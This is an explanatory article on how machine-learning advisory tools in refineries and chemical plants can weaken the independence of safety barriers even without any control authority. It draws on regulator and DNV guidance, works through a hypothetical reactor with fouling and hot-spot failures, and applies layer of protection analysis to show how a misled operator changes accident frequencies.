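# AI advice and the independence of safety barriers in industrial plants

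## How a plant is controlled, protected and advised

Refineries, chemical works and offshore platforms hold large amounts of flammable, toxic or hot material, often under pressure. A few operators run each plant from screens in a control room. Control systems keep the process steady, and safety systems shut it down when it leaves safe limits. Plant owners have also been adding software, some of it built on machine learning, that gives operators predictions, diagnoses or recommendations.

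An advisory tool of this kind cannot operate a valve or pump or change a setpoint (the target value that a controller maintains), so it can affect safety only indirectly. Many of a plant's protections start with a person noticing that something has gone wrong, and that person is often the one who has been following the advice. Bad advice may therefore weaken protections that the software is not connected to.

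### The layers of protection

The control function, which is partly automatic and partly manual, keeps the process at its intended conditions in normal operation. Sensors measure temperatures, pressures, flows and levels. A controller compares each measurement with its setpoint and adjusts a valve or a pump to reduce the difference. Operators do by hand what the automation does not cover.

*Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), distinguishes two sets of limits. Control keeps the process within its normal operating limits. The safe operating limits lie further out, and crossing them marks the onset of a hazard. Alarms belong between the two sets, and automatic protection acts at the safe operating limits.

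An alarm alerts the operator to a condition that requires a timely response, such as a broken pump or a temperature that has drifted. *Plug holes in Swiss cheese model* (*Chemical Engineering Progress*, 2017) describes alarms as among the first layers that keep a hazard from growing into an accident. Under HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, an alarm that counts as protection against a major accident includes a sensor, an annunciator (the horn, lamp or screen message), an operator who responds, and the equipment through which the response takes effect, so it gives no protection without the operator. According to HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*, every alarm should also have a defined response and sound early enough for the operator to carry it out. HSE limits how much risk reduction a plant may claim for this layer.

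A safety function is separate from control. It brings the process to a safe state when a measurement passes a limit or when a person activates it. *AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024) describes the usual automatic arrangement on a pressure vessel, in which pressure sensors feed a programmable safety controller that closes a shutdown valve if the pressure goes too high. Engineers call this a trip. HSE advises against trips that reset themselves, unless the plant can justify them. An interlock prevents the operator or the control system from taking an action that could start a hazard.

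Plants also have purely mechanical protection. A spring holds a relief valve shut until the pressure in the vessel overcomes it, and the valve then releases the contents to a flare or a catch tank. A bund, or dike, is a wall built around a tank to contain spills. HSE recommends relief valves alongside electronic protection because the two work on different principles, so a software fault or a loss of power is unlikely to disable both.

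### Barriers, unsafe states and detection

Norway's offshore safety regulator, called the Petroleum Safety Authority until 2024 and now the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority (Havtil), bases much of its thinking on barriers. A barrier is a measure meant to stop a hazardous condition from arising or from growing into an accident. *Principles for barrier management in the petroleum industry* (Petroleum Safety Authority Norway, 2017) starts from the premise that things will sometimes go wrong however well a company designs and runs a facility, and that barriers are there for those times.

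The regulator divides a barrier into three types of element, which it sums up as "who does what with which equipment". Technical elements are equipment and systems. Organisational elements are people with a defined role and the competence for it. Operational elements are the actions those people must perform.

When gas leaks on a platform, for example, gas detectors trigger an automatic response that disconnects ignition sources and shuts down production. The control-room operator can then release the pressure of the gas still in the pipes by hand. The panel, the relief valves and the flare stack are technical elements of that barrier, the operator is an organisational element, and the operator's actions at the panel are an operational element. A written procedure is useful, but the regulator does not count it as a barrier element. In its audits, the regulator found that companies had identified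 only to a limited extent what people contribute to their barriers, and it revised the memorandum partly for that reason.

An unsafe state is a process condition that will or may lead to an accident unless something intervenes. Safety engineers often draw it as the knot of a bowtie, with the causes on the left and the possible consequences on the right. *"State of the art" for responsible use of artificial intelligence* (Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues, 2024), a report by the assurance company DNV for Havtil, applies this diagram to AI. Barriers to the left of the knot prevent the unsafe state, and those to the right keep it from escalating.

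Detection is the step in which an instrument or a person recognises the unsafe state. Passive barriers, such as fire walls, work without it, but active barriers need something to trigger them. In a trip, a sensor detects the unsafe state. In a relief valve, the pressure itself triggers the valve by pushing against the spring. Where an operator has to press a button, the operator must first realise that it is time to press it, with or without the help of an alarm.

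The Petroleum Safety Authority Norway prefers passive barriers to active ones, and automatic activation to manual. It still gives people a role because they can recognise new patterns and handle situations that nobody planned for, although they also misread complex situations and sometimes act slowly.

### Two senses of independence

Several layers protect a plant better than one only in so far as they do not all fail together. The most useful account of what this demands of control and safety systems comes from SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute that studied the matter for the regulator. Onshus, Bodsberg and colleagues (2023), in *ICT security and independence*, start from the definition in probability theory. Let A be the failure of one system and B the failure of another. The two are independent if

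P(B | A) = P(B),

that is, if B is exactly as likely after A has happened as before. Only then can an engineer multiply:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B).

If their failures were independent, two systems that each fail once in a hundred demands would fail together once in ten thousand. When failures tend to occur together, the joint failure rate is higher. Reliability engineers measure this dependence with the β factor, roughly the share of failures that affect several units at once. IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, sets the lowest available value for safety logic at 0.5 per cent.

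Onshus and colleagues sort dependencies into four kinds, which can overlap:

- Functional dependency: one system needs another in order to work, as a pump needs its cooling.
- Cascading failure: a fault in one system causes a fault in the next.
- Common components: the same part or the same software belongs to both systems.
- Common location: the same surroundings, or the same personnel, can affect both.

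A Norwegian production facility typically has a process control system and three safety systems: process shutdown, fire and gas detection, and emergency shutdown. These are nominally separate, but the researchers list many things they share, including operator stations, communication channels, firewalls, clocks and configuration tools. Using separate networks helps only partly, because many messages still have to pass between them.

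The harm can also occur without any apparent breakdown. Many plant sensors report their readings as an electric current between 4 and 20 milliamperes. Suppose a reading of 8 milliamperes should trigger a safe action, but the safety system receives 16 instead. Because 16 is a valid value, the system accepts it and does not take the safe action.

The study found that Norwegian facilities may meet the regulator's demand for independence, but nobody has the documents to show it. Suppliers generally had no standard documentation to prove that their systems could not harm one another, and the operating companies had none. The usual analyses can easily miss a connection between two systems. Whole-facility risk studies are coarse, and for oil and gas releases they normally begin at the leak, after control and process shutdown have failed to prevent it. Reliability studies are more detailed but cover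 one system at a time. The study relied on interviews and a literature review and measured no failure rates, so it is good evidence that companies assume independence without checking it, but weaker evidence of how often the assumption is false.

What SINTEF mostly examined is technical independence. Two systems have it if they share no sensors, hardware, software or data whose failure would disable both. Sometimes an engineer can very nearly guarantee it in one direction. A data diode is a network device that physically lets data flow only one way, so a computer on the far side can receive plant measurements and has no path back. (The guarantee lasts as long as the diode is the only connection. The researchers found that many users add other routes so that they can reconfigure equipment remotely.)

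Barrier independence is broader than technical independence. A barrier is independent in this sense if it still works when the event it guards against has happened, whatever the cause, including when people must act. The regulator's wording tends toward this broader meaning. In its guideline to the barrier rule, Havtil explains that a single fault or incident should not be able to impair several important barriers at once, and it counts personnel and their actions among the elements of a barrier. An engineer can check technical independence from drawings and network diagrams, but barrier independence also depends on what the operator knows and believes at the time, which these documents do not show.

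### What advisory tools do

Markussen and colleagues describe an advisory system as one that analyses data to suggest what to do next and to support the operator's situation awareness, meaning a correct picture of what the process is doing and where it is heading. They note that few established standards exist for such systems, while safety systems must meet strict ones. Partly for that reason, they expected AI to be used first in advice and documents and later in control functions. They did not expect it in safety functions in the near future. Myklebust and colleagues describe the same progression with a scale borrowed from aviation: software that assists a person, collaborates with one, or operates on its own. Advisory tools are at the assisting end of this scale.

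The tools differ in what they tell the operator.

**Optimisation tools** recommend settings that yield more product or use less energy. Ocean Energy Resources (2026) reported that the Norwegian energy company Equinor uses AI tools in oilfield planning to generate thousands of development scenarios for experts to consider. This work is done in an office rather than a control room, but in both cases a person chooses from what the software proposes.

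**Predictive maintenance tools** estimate when a machine will fail so that a crew can repair it beforehand. According to Rigzone's *Equinor Says AI Saved It $130MM in 2025* (2026), Equinor has 24,000 sensors on more than 700 rotating machines, and by its own estimate this monitoring has saved $120 million since 2020. Equinor (2026) also says it now uses AI on a large scale both offshore and on land.

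**Fault diagnosis tools** identify the likely cause of a pattern of measurements. If the flow through a cooling circuit falls while its pump runs normally, the tool might indicate a blocked filter. Some tools only flag that a pattern is unusual.

**Alarm ranking tools** exist because a single disturbance can set off more alarms than anyone can read. Plants have long used fixed rules to limit such floods. For example, HSE lists a rule that suppresses the "high" alarm once the "high-high" alarm for the same measurement has sounded. A ranking tool goes further by ordering the alarms by presumed importance, so the operator sees the lowest-ranked alarms last.

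**Language-model assistants** answer questions in ordinary language, using models trained on vast amounts of text. An operator could ask what an alarm means or which procedure applies, and get a paragraph in reply instead of having to consult a manual.

### The example reactor

The later arguments use a small imaginary plant as an example. It is a stirred tank in which a liquid feed reacts and gives off heat. Cooling water runs through a jacket around the tank, and product flows out at the bottom.

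In steady operation the cooling removes heat as fast as the reaction releases it. If T is the temperature in the tank and T_c that of the cooling water, the cooling removes heat at the rate

q = U × A × (T − T_c),

where A is the area of the cooling surface and U measures how easily heat passes through it. IChemE's *Technical Process Safety Seminar*, training material from the Institution of Chemical Engineers, shows why this balance can be stable. Let the tank warm slightly above the balance point, and the cooling gains more than the reaction does, so the temperature falls back. But this holds only over a limited range. Heat removal rises in a straight line with temperature while heat production rises exponentially, as the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) explains in a bulletin on runaway reactions, and at some higher temperature the reaction wins. The alarm and the trip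 are there to act well before that point.

The temperatures below are round numbers for illustration.

| Part | Source of its data | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature control | Control thermometer | Adjusts the cooling-water valve to hold 80 °C |
| Feed control | Feed flow meter | Holds the feed rate that the operator has entered |
| Temperature alarm | Alarm thermometer | Sounds at 90 °C; the operator then cuts the feed |
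| Temperature trip | Trip thermometer | Closes a separate feed valve at 100 °C, or when the operator presses the stop button |
| Relief valve | None; the pressure in the tank opens it | Vents the tank to a catch vessel |
| Advisory tool | Feed analyser and its own cooling-water thermometer | Displays a recommended feed rate |

The advisory tool is a machine-learning model trained on the plant's past production records. The feed varies a little from one delivery to the next, and so does the best rate for adding it. A higher rate makes more product and more heat per hour, so the temperature controller opens the cooling-water valve further, which leaves less cooling in reserve. The tool runs on its own computer with its own screen, and no cable connects it to the controllers, the alarm or the trip, so it is technically independent of them by the definition above.

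The operator reads the recommended rate and either enters it as the new feed setpoint or keeps the old one. On an ordinary shift this happens about once an hour. The changes are small, the tank stays within a degree or two of 80 °C, and neither the alarm nor the trip activates.

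## The engineering argument: how separate systems can still fail together

The example reactor's advisory tool is technically independent of the controllers, the alarm and the trip. In their report for DNV, Markussen and colleagues explain why this independence does not prove that the plant is safe. They rely on engineering reasoning that a reader can check step by step, and present no experiments or failure statistics of their own on this point.

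### From advice to an unsafe state

The AI system gives the operator wrong advice. The operator acts on it through the control function, for instance by entering a new setpoint. The control function then works as designed and drives the process into an unsafe state.

Because the control function is healthy, the operator can also use it to bring the process back, so Markussen and colleagues accept that it may be part of an independent barrier. The weak point is detection. If the control function's sensors raise an alarm, it prompts the operator to act. Without one, the same operator who has just accepted the tool's advice has to understand the process well enough to see that something is wrong.

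More generally, for a barrier to work whatever the cause of the trouble, something or someone must detect the unsafe state early enough to act, without relying on the system that contains the AI. DNV applies this rule to manual override, backup control functions and safety functions. An override button whose software runs on the same hardware as the AI does not count as independent.

The words "whatever caused the trouble" make the operator's job easier than it may sound. An operator who sees that the tank is too hot can cut the feed without knowing whether the advice, a valve or the cooling was at fault. *AI on the fast track*, a summary by the regulator Havtil, calls for detecting both that an unsafe condition exists and what caused it. Identifying the cause as well is harder, and DNV's argument does not require it.

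DNV's bowtie diagram for AI includes restricting AI to advice on its left, preventive side, so that people take part in critical decisions, and manual override on its right side. On the example reactor, both measures depend on the same operator. A mistaken belief that leads the operator to accept bad advice can also delay the override, so it would be wrong to count the two as separate barriers.

Better software would make the chain start less often, but nobody could show that it never starts. Markussen and colleagues point out that ordinary software has the same problem. The possible combinations and sequences of inputs are usually far too many to test, and engineers have no agreed method for calculating how likely it is that a serious weakness exists or that inputs exposing it will occur. Years of trouble-free operation provide only limited reassurance, because future inputs may be new.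 They regard AI as often a special case of this problem, though one that can make it worse. The argument therefore requires only that the AI tool is sometimes wrong, not that it is especially unreliable.

### Which barriers need a person

DNV describes four strategies that industries use against faulty software and divides two of them in half, which gives six cases.

| Case | What keeps the process or people safe | What detects the unsafe state |
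|---|---|---|
| Backup control function, started by hand | A second control function takes over | The operator |
| Advisory tool beside a separate control function | The operator uses the control function to recover | An alarm from the control function or, without one, the operator |
| Safety function, started automatically | A shutdown | The safety function's own sensors |
| Safety function, started by hand | A shutdown | The operator |
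| Operational restrictions | People stay out of the danger zone | No detection needed |
| Control function built to high integrity | The control function itself seldom fails dangerously | No separate detection assumed |

**Backup control** is for processes that cannot safely be stopped. Some drilling rigs, for example, hold their place at sea with computer-controlled thrusters and would drift if these were switched off. If the normal control function malfunctions, a second one has to take over. When no instrument can detect every kind of malfunction, the operator has to notice the problem, start the backup in time and, if the backup is manual, be able to run it whatever the conditions.

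The advisory case described above needs a person even when an alarm sounds. The alarm only means that the operator does not have to discover the problem unaided.

Automatic safety functions are the strongest of the active barriers here, provided that the quantities they measure are enough to distinguish safe process conditions from unsafe ones. A pressure trip protects against high pressure from any source, but not against a danger that leaves the pressure unchanged. DNV was considering AI inside the control function, but the reasoning also applies to AI advice, because a pressure sensor responds in the same way whether a computer or a misled operator raised the pressure.

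Advice can still weaken an automatic trip if it leads to less testing. Markussen and colleagues warn that companies may cite advisory software that monitors equipment as a reason to test that equipment less often. A dangerous hidden fault would then stay hidden for longer. Even if a trip's sensors are entirely independent of the software, the trip will not work if its valve has seized and nobody has tested it.

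Manual safety functions cover hazards that sensors miss. DNV says that a company relying on one will typically need a detailed risk analysis of the control function. The analysts have to identify what could go wrong, work out how a person could notice each condition if no alarm sounds, and judge whether that person could realistically press the button in time. This is much more demanding than showing that a pressure switch closes a valve.

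The last two cases avoid the detection problem in different ways. Keeping people away from a crane while it lifts doesn't prevent the load from falling, but it limits injuries if it does. Building control functions to high integrity is the usual approach for critical systems in aircraft, trains and cars, where suppliers can spread the large cost over many identical units. The petroleum industry mostly relies on the other strategies and accepts that its control functions will occasionally fail.

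### First failure: a fouled cooler

The example reactor shows how much protection remains when the advice is wrong but the sensors are in the right place. Over several months, deposits (called fouling) have built up on the inner wall of the cooling jacket. They slow the flow of heat, so U in the cooling formula falls.

Some invented figures make the effect visible. Suppose that U × A was 10 kilowatts per degree when the jacket was clean, and that the water in the jacket averages 20 °C with the valve fully open. At a tank temperature of 80 °C, the most heat the clean jacket could remove was

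10 × (80 − 20) = 600 kilowatts.

Fouling has since cut U by 30 per cent, so the limit is now

7 × (80 − 20) = 420 kilowatts.

The reaction is giving off 400 kilowatts. The temperature controller has opened the cooling-water valve almost fully to compensate, so the thermometer still reads 80 °C.

A new delivery of feed arrives, and the tool recommends raising the feed rate by a quarter. The tool has data on the feed and the cooling water temperature, but none on the state of the jacket wall. Its training records come from a time when the jacket was clean. The advice would have been sound then, because a quarter more feed means about 500 kilowatts, well below 600. Markussen and colleagues call this kind of fault "model deterioration" and list physical changes in equipment among its causes.

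The operator enters the new rate. The controller opens the valve as far as it goes, but the reaction now releases 80 kilowatts more than the jacket can remove, and the tank warms. Leaving aside the heat that enters with the feed and leaves with the product, and assuming that the reaction gave off no extra heat as it warmed, the temperature would level off at

20 + 500 ÷ 7 ≈ 91 °C.

That is already above the alarm limit of 90 °C. In reality a warmer reaction runs faster, so the temperature keeps climbing.

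At 90 °C the alarm sounds. Its thermometer has no connection to the tool, so the operator now has evidence that did not come from the tool. If the operator cuts the feed now, the episode ends. But the tool's screen still shows the higher rate, because neither the feed nor the cooling water has changed, and an operator who trusts it might take the alarm for a brief overshoot after the earlier feed change and wait. (Later sections examine how readily people do this.) If the operator waits too long, the trip closes the separate feed valve at 100 °C, whatever the operator believes.

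If the trip works, the plant probably loses only some production. On paper, three measures could have kept the advice from causing an accident before the relief valve was needed: the operator's judgement of the advice, the operator's response to the alarm, and the trip. But a single wrong belief could defeat the first two together.

The operator also had a chance to catch the error before entering anything. The cooling-water valve was almost fully open at an ordinary feed rate, which a clean jacket would never have required. Someone who knew the reactor well might have seen that no cooling was left for a higher rate. Knowing how the model computes a feed rate would not have revealed the deposits. This is why Markussen and colleagues think that, in most cases, a deep understanding of the process is far more valuable for detecting errors than an understanding of how the AI works.

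### Second failure: a hot spot

In the second failure, the jacket is clean and the tool again recommends raising the feed rate by a quarter. At the higher rate, some of the feed collects and reacts in a corner that the stirrer barely reaches. The control, alarm and trip thermometers are all in the well-mixed part of the tank.

Suppose that 20 of the reaction's 500 kilowatts stay in the corner. Suppose also that the corner holds 500 kilograms of liquid, that each kilogram takes 3 kilojoules to warm by one degree, and that no heat escapes to the rest of the tank. In one hour the corner then warms by

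(20 × 3,600) ÷ (500 × 3) = 48 °C,

which takes it from 80 °C to 128 °C. A real pocket would lose some heat to its surroundings, so this is an extreme case. It does show how little heat is needed: 4 per cent of the total is enough to heat a small, isolated pocket dangerously.

All three thermometers still read about 80 °C, which is correct for the liquid around them, so neither the alarm nor the trip activates. The thermometers may have no components in common and still all miss the hot spot, because they all sit in the well-mixed liquid. The stop button would work, but the operator has no clear reason to press it. The relief valve remains, though it opens only after the pressure has risen, and a fast reaction may produce gas more quickly than the valve can release it.

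The only clue is faint and misleading. Because 20 kilowatts never reach the jacket, the controller supplies slightly less cooling water than expected from the feed rate. With a clean jacket, the water would settle at an average of 32 °C instead of 30 °C. Most people would take a slightly less open valve as a good sign. To spot the problem, an operator would need to calculate the expected heat, compare it with the heat removed and take a 4 per cent difference seriously, even though ordinary variation in the feed could produce the same difference.

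Similar hot spots have destroyed equipment. At a plant in Himeji, Japan, in 2012, acrylic acid stood above a tank's cooling coils, where nothing mixed or cooled it. According to *Several Small Changes Can Add Up to a Big Problem*, a safety bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, the liquid heated up, particularly at the top, until the tank exploded. At Shell's plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands, in 2014, an operator decided that a reactor was warming too slowly during start-up and raised the heating rate by hand. IChemE attributes the resulting overpressure to hot spots. Flows and levels were fluctuating widely and alarms were sounding regularly, but people expected this from earlier restarts, so nobody recognised the runaway.

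At Moerdijk the decision to go faster was the operator's own, so this kind of failure does not require advisory software. A badly mixed tank with badly placed thermometers is dangerous whoever runs it. In the example, the tool adds a push towards a higher feed rate and, once the temperature holds steady at 80 °C, apparent confirmation that the advice was good. Markussen and colleagues likewise say that the detection problem is not new and often accompanies automation of any kind, and that AI can in some cases make it worse.

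Safety engineers already have a method suited to such cases, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which starts from a model of who and what controls the process and what feedback they receive. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) explains that the method treats unsafe interactions as a possible cause of accidents even when no component has failed. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) reports that analysts studying human operators commonly look for poor feedback, a mistaken mental model of the system, and errors in outside information such as procedures or instructions. The hot spot involves all three, even though no part is broken. No thermometer measures the temperature in the corner, the operator believes the tank is evenly mixed, and the recommended feed rate is wrong.

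### Why an alarm may be absent

"Alarm" here can mean either the tool's warning that its own advice is unreliable or the plant's warning that the process is in trouble. Each can fail to appear, for different reasons.

#### The model does not recognise unfamiliar conditions

Unless its developers have added a check, a machine-learning model produces a recommendation from whatever inputs it receives, even in a situation its training data did not cover. *Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection with Gaussian Processes* (2024) describes how deep neural networks can give wrong answers with high confidence when the data differ from their training data. Its case studies used images, so they do not show how often a feed-rate model would do the same.

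The underlying mismatch is common in industry. *TARD* (2025), which proposes a fault-detection method for changing conditions, notes that industrial systems vary so much that engineers struggle to collect comprehensive training data. Markussen and colleagues add that plants usually have plenty of records from normal operation but few from faults and accidents. A model therefore tends to have the least training data on faults and accidents, when bad advice would matter most.

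Developers can add software that flags unfamiliar inputs or attaches a confidence level to each answer, and DNV counts such methods among the preventive barriers. But even a perfect check for unfamiliar inputs would have missed the fouled jacket. The type of feed and the cooling water temperature were both familiar, so every number the tool received was within the range of its past data, and the fouling itself was not among its inputs.

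#### The deviation stays within limits

A plant alarm compares a measurement with a limit, and a process can lose its safety margin without crossing any limit. Suppose the tool had recommended only 5 per cent more feed for the fouled reactor. The reaction would release 420 kilowatts, exactly as much as the jacket could remove. The thermometer would read 80 °C with the valve fully open, and the plant would have no cooling in reserve. If the cooling water then warmed by a few degrees on a hot afternoon, the tank would warm by at least as much.

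Markussen and colleagues observe that people struggle to spot small deviations however much they know, and that this matters most when the plant also runs close to its limits. Both conditions can easily arise at once when a plant uses an optimisation tool, since unused cooling capacity looks like room for more production. The plant could handle this case with an alarm on the valve position, but only if an engineer had thought of it beforehand.

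#### Shared data mislead the tool and the operator

The example tool has its own sensors, but many products do not. Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026) describes an assistant for operators that Honeywell built on its existing control system. The assistant combines the plant's history with live data. This is a sensible design, but it means the tool and the operator's screens may draw on the same measurements.

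If the control thermometer drifted to read 8 degrees too low, the controller would hold the indicated temperature at 80 °C while the tank was really at 88 °C. If the reactor's tool also used that thermometer, an operator who checked the tool's advice against the main temperature display would find that the two agreed, because both relied on the same faulty instrument. The separate alarm thermometer would show 88 °C, two degrees below the alarm limit. If the plant had saved money by using the control thermometer for the alarm as well, the alarm would not sound until the tank reached 98 °C.

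DNV says in general terms that measurements from the process may not be independent information if a common cause failure affects the system that controls the process. The advice to "check the tool against the plant" therefore helps only when the operator knows where each number comes from.

Keeping all the data separate can also make the tool's advice worse. In the fouled-jacket example, the tool gave bad advice partly because it had no access to the valve position. With that signal from the control system, a suitable model could have inferred that the jacket was losing capacity. More plant data may make the tool right more often while making its errors harder for the operator to catch. Which effect is larger depends on which measurements the tool uses and whether the alarm and trip have others.

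### Can the operator be the barrier?

An operator can have full control of a plant and still be wrong about its condition, and both reactor failures begin that way. Suppliers tend to regard the operator's presence as a strength. Emerson's *Industrial AI Is Improving Operator Decision‑Making Without Taking Control* (2026), from a company that sells control systems, argues that the most valuable industrial AI today supports operators without removing them from control. DNV's argument is consistent with that as a description of who moves the valves.

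Koelemij (2026), a consultant with more than 45 years in process automation, develops this argument further in his essay *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process*. He distinguishes an AI system's capability (what it can do) from its authority (what it may change in the real world), and thinks authority creates the decisive risk. An advisory system can be wrong, he writes, but "the human remains the final barrier between the recommendation and the consequence". He therefore thinks the main question about advisory AI is whether it can produce an unsafe answer, while the question for systems with authority is whether they can create an unsafe process condition.

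The fouled reactor does not fit that division. Its tool had no authority, yet its unsafe answer became an unsafe process condition as soon as the operator typed it in. Koelemij concedes in the same essay that "advice can still influence action", and he includes the operator's understanding of plant conditions among the things that AI can shape. If AI can shape that understanding, the human cannot be a final barrier that is independent of the advice.

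His distinction still has some force. An operator who must type in a setpoint has a chance to look at the valve position first, which is lost when software changes the setpoint directly. How much withholding authority from the software helps depends on whether operators use that chance, and Markussen and colleagues fear that they often will not. They describe operators who end up accepting the system's proposals and become trained "button pushers", no longer able to monitor it properly. In such a control room, the tool would in practice have much of the authority that its designers withheld.

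The two sides nearly agree on the remedy. Koelemij insists that the process must remain safe when the AI is wrong, and that protective functions must be out of its reach. The disagreement is mostly about how reassuring the word "advisory" should be.

Equinor's safety specialists start from a different place. Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk*, fit AI into the barrier thinking that the company already uses, and they allow it three roles:

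- AI can itself be a technical barrier element, for example by shutting down equipment.
- It can influence how well technical barrier elements work, for example by monitoring their condition.
- It can influence how well people perform safety-critical tasks, for example by diagnosing the state of the plant while alarms flood the control room.

They call the last two roles "performance shaping factors", meaning conditions that make a task or a piece of equipment more or less likely to succeed. The pitfalls they describe include models that drift, training data with too few abnormal events, and operators who rely too heavily on the system or lose their skills.

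This balances the two reactor failures, which show only how advice can do harm. A different tool on the same reactor might have compared valve positions month by month and warned of the fouling weeks before anyone raised the feed. An assessment that counted only the ways advice misleads would reject that tool along with the harmful one. Ringstad and colleagues share DNV's discomfort with the human as a last resort, however, and criticise existing approaches for relying too much on people as the ultimate barrier and for assuming that human oversight is possible and feasible.

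Their framework is a proposal, and they say that practical tools and methods still have to follow. It also has a gap, because it links an AI application only to the barrier elements or safety-critical tasks that the application supports. The example reactor's feed-rate tool supports neither, since recommending a production rate is not a safety task. An analyst who looked only for tools that assist with alarms would therefore miss it, even though the person who reads its recommendation must also answer the temperature alarm. Ringstad and colleagues do say that AI will also affect conditions outside the barriers and that the approach could be extended to cover them.

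Current practice in risk analysis suggests that an operator who has made a mistake can still count as a barrier if a separate instrument alerts them in time to correct it. Process Improvement Institute (2026), a consultancy, analyses a plant that feeds liquid from storage spheres to a vaporiser. The hazard arises when the operator, who relies on a level indicator, fails to switch away from a nearly empty sphere in time. The analysis does not count that indicator or its low-level alarm as barriers, because they are part of the cause. It lists the operator's response to an alarm from a separate transmitter in the safety system as a possible human barrier, with more than 60 minutes to switch spheres.

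So the analysts will count on a person who has already made a mistake if a separate instrument gives a new signal early enough for them to respond. The alarm in the fouled reactor meets the first condition, and it meets the second if the tank heats slowly enough. In the hot-spot case the operator gets no new signal. Neither condition covers what the operator believes when the signal arrives. An operator who forgot to switch tanks will probably welcome the reminder, but one who has just followed a confident recommendation has a reason to doubt the alarm.

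## What the loss of independence costs in numbers

How much it matters that an operator doubts an alarm depends on what else protects the plant. Safety engineers usually work this out with layer of protection analysis (LOPA). A team takes one event that could start an accident (the initiating event) and estimates how many times a year it happens. The team then multiplies that frequency by the probability that each protective layer fails when the plant needs it:

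accidents per year = f × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ …

Here f is the frequency of the initiating event, and each p is the probability that one layer fails on demand. A layer with a p of 0.1 fails once in ten demands, so it divides the accident frequency by 10. Engineers call this divisor the layer's risk reduction factor.

### Which layers count

Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities is correct only if the layers fail independently, so LOPA sets conditions for including a layer. *The Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) method* (Frederickson, 2002) reproduces a draft annex to IEC 61511, the process industry's version of IEC 61508. The draft requires a layer to reduce the risk at least tenfold, be designed for the specific hazard, work dependably, allow regular testing and be independent of the other layers. Training slides from Purdue University add that it must also be independent of the initiating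 event. If a control loop's failure caused the incident, the analyst may not count equipment from that loop as protection.

The draft annex works through a batch reactor in which high pressure could rupture a plastic column and start a fire. The first initiating event is a loss of cooling water, which the team puts at once in ten years. The team credits a factor of 10 each to four measures: control of ignition sources, the automatic temperature loop, the operator's response to a low-flow alarm, and restricted access to the area. A relief valve earns a factor of 100. The result is

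0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0000001 fires a year.

The second initiating event is a failure of the temperature loop, which also occurs once in ten years. The loop cannot protect against its own failure, so the team removes it from the list, and the result is ten times higher.

The team keeps the alarm on the list both times because its flow transmitter feeds a different controller from the temperature loop, and it gives the operator a p of 0.1 because someone is always in the control room. The team checks wiring and staffing, but not what the operator believes when the alarm sounds. The example hardly needs that check, since neither initiating event begins with an operator's decision.

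### The limits on credit

Markussen and colleagues report that the standards recommend a risk reduction factor of at most 10 for any barrier that a person must activate. Guidance on IEC 61511 from the International Electrotechnical Commission, IEC (2003), is slightly more permissive. A plant may claim up to 10 for an operator's response to an alarm without applying the standard to that response, and more only if it designs the whole chain to the standard, from the sensor to the equipment the operator uses. Even a factor of 10 requires training and a documented response that the operator has time to carry out.

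HSE, the British regulator, also assumes that an operator in a well-designed system typically fails once in ten demands. It accepts once in a hundred as the best achievable, with exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* reports that some practitioners give alarms no credit, while others claim a risk reduction factor of more than 10. The limit of 10 is therefore a convention about what engineers may claim and doesn't measure how often a particular operator fails.

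A second limit concerns the initiating event. Markussen and colleagues write that if a function controls a hazardous process and was not built to a safety standard, analysts must assume that a dangerous undetected fault occurs more often than once in ten years. HSE puts the limit at 0.00001 failures an hour, which is about 0.088 a year, or once in 11 years, so "ten years" is the same limit rounded. The consultancy Kenexis traces the limit to clause 8.2.2 of IEC 61511, which Kenexis calls probably the most argued-over sentence in the standard. A company that wants to claim a lower rate for a controller must treat it as a safety system.

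The standard also limits how many times the ordinary control system can count as a protection layer. Derbyshire (2016), in *The long awaited IEC 61511 edition 2 and what it means*, explains that each such layer can be credited with reducing risk by a factor of at most 10. An analyst may claim only one layer if the control system caused the initial problem, and two if it did not. Wrong AI advice reaches the process through a control system that is working properly, so an analyst who classed it as operator error could apparently claim two layers.

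Strictly, the ten-year limit does not cover advisory tools, because they do not control anything. But there is no obvious reason to assume a lower rate of dangerous errors for a tool built without a safety standard than for a controller built the same way, and 0.1 a year is already generous. The example reactor's tool makes about one recommendation an hour. If the operator followed every one, 0.1 dangerous errors a year would mean one in about 88,000 recommendations.

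The analysis may also omit bad advice. IEC lets the team judge when to list operator errors among the causes of a hazard. If the team doesn't list "operator enters a wrong recommendation", the calculation leaves out that risk, however few layers protect against it.

### The reactor, worked through

All the figures in this calculation are assumptions. Suppose that 0.1 times a year the tool recommends a dangerously high feed rate and the operator enters it. The operator then misses the alarm, or responds too late, with probability 0.1. The trip fails with probability 0.01. If these failures are independent, the result is

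0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 accidents a year,

or one in 10,000 years. Now suppose that having followed the advice makes the operator more likely to dismiss the alarm, so that the probability of failure rises to 0.5. The accident frequency becomes 0.0005. An analyst who applied the independence rule strictly would give the operator no credit, because the operator took part in the initiating event, and would arrive at 0.001.

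| Situation | Operator fails | Trip fails | Accidents a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm and trip, operator unaffected by the advice | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Alarm and trip, operator misled by the advice | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.0005 |
| Trip only, no credit for the operator | 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Alarm but no trip, operator unaffected | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Alarm but no trip, operator misled | 0.5 | 1 | 0.05 |
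| No alarm, no effective trip, no other detection | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The calculation leaves out the relief valve, which a fast reaction might overwhelm. Wherever the valve could cope, it would lower the frequency further.

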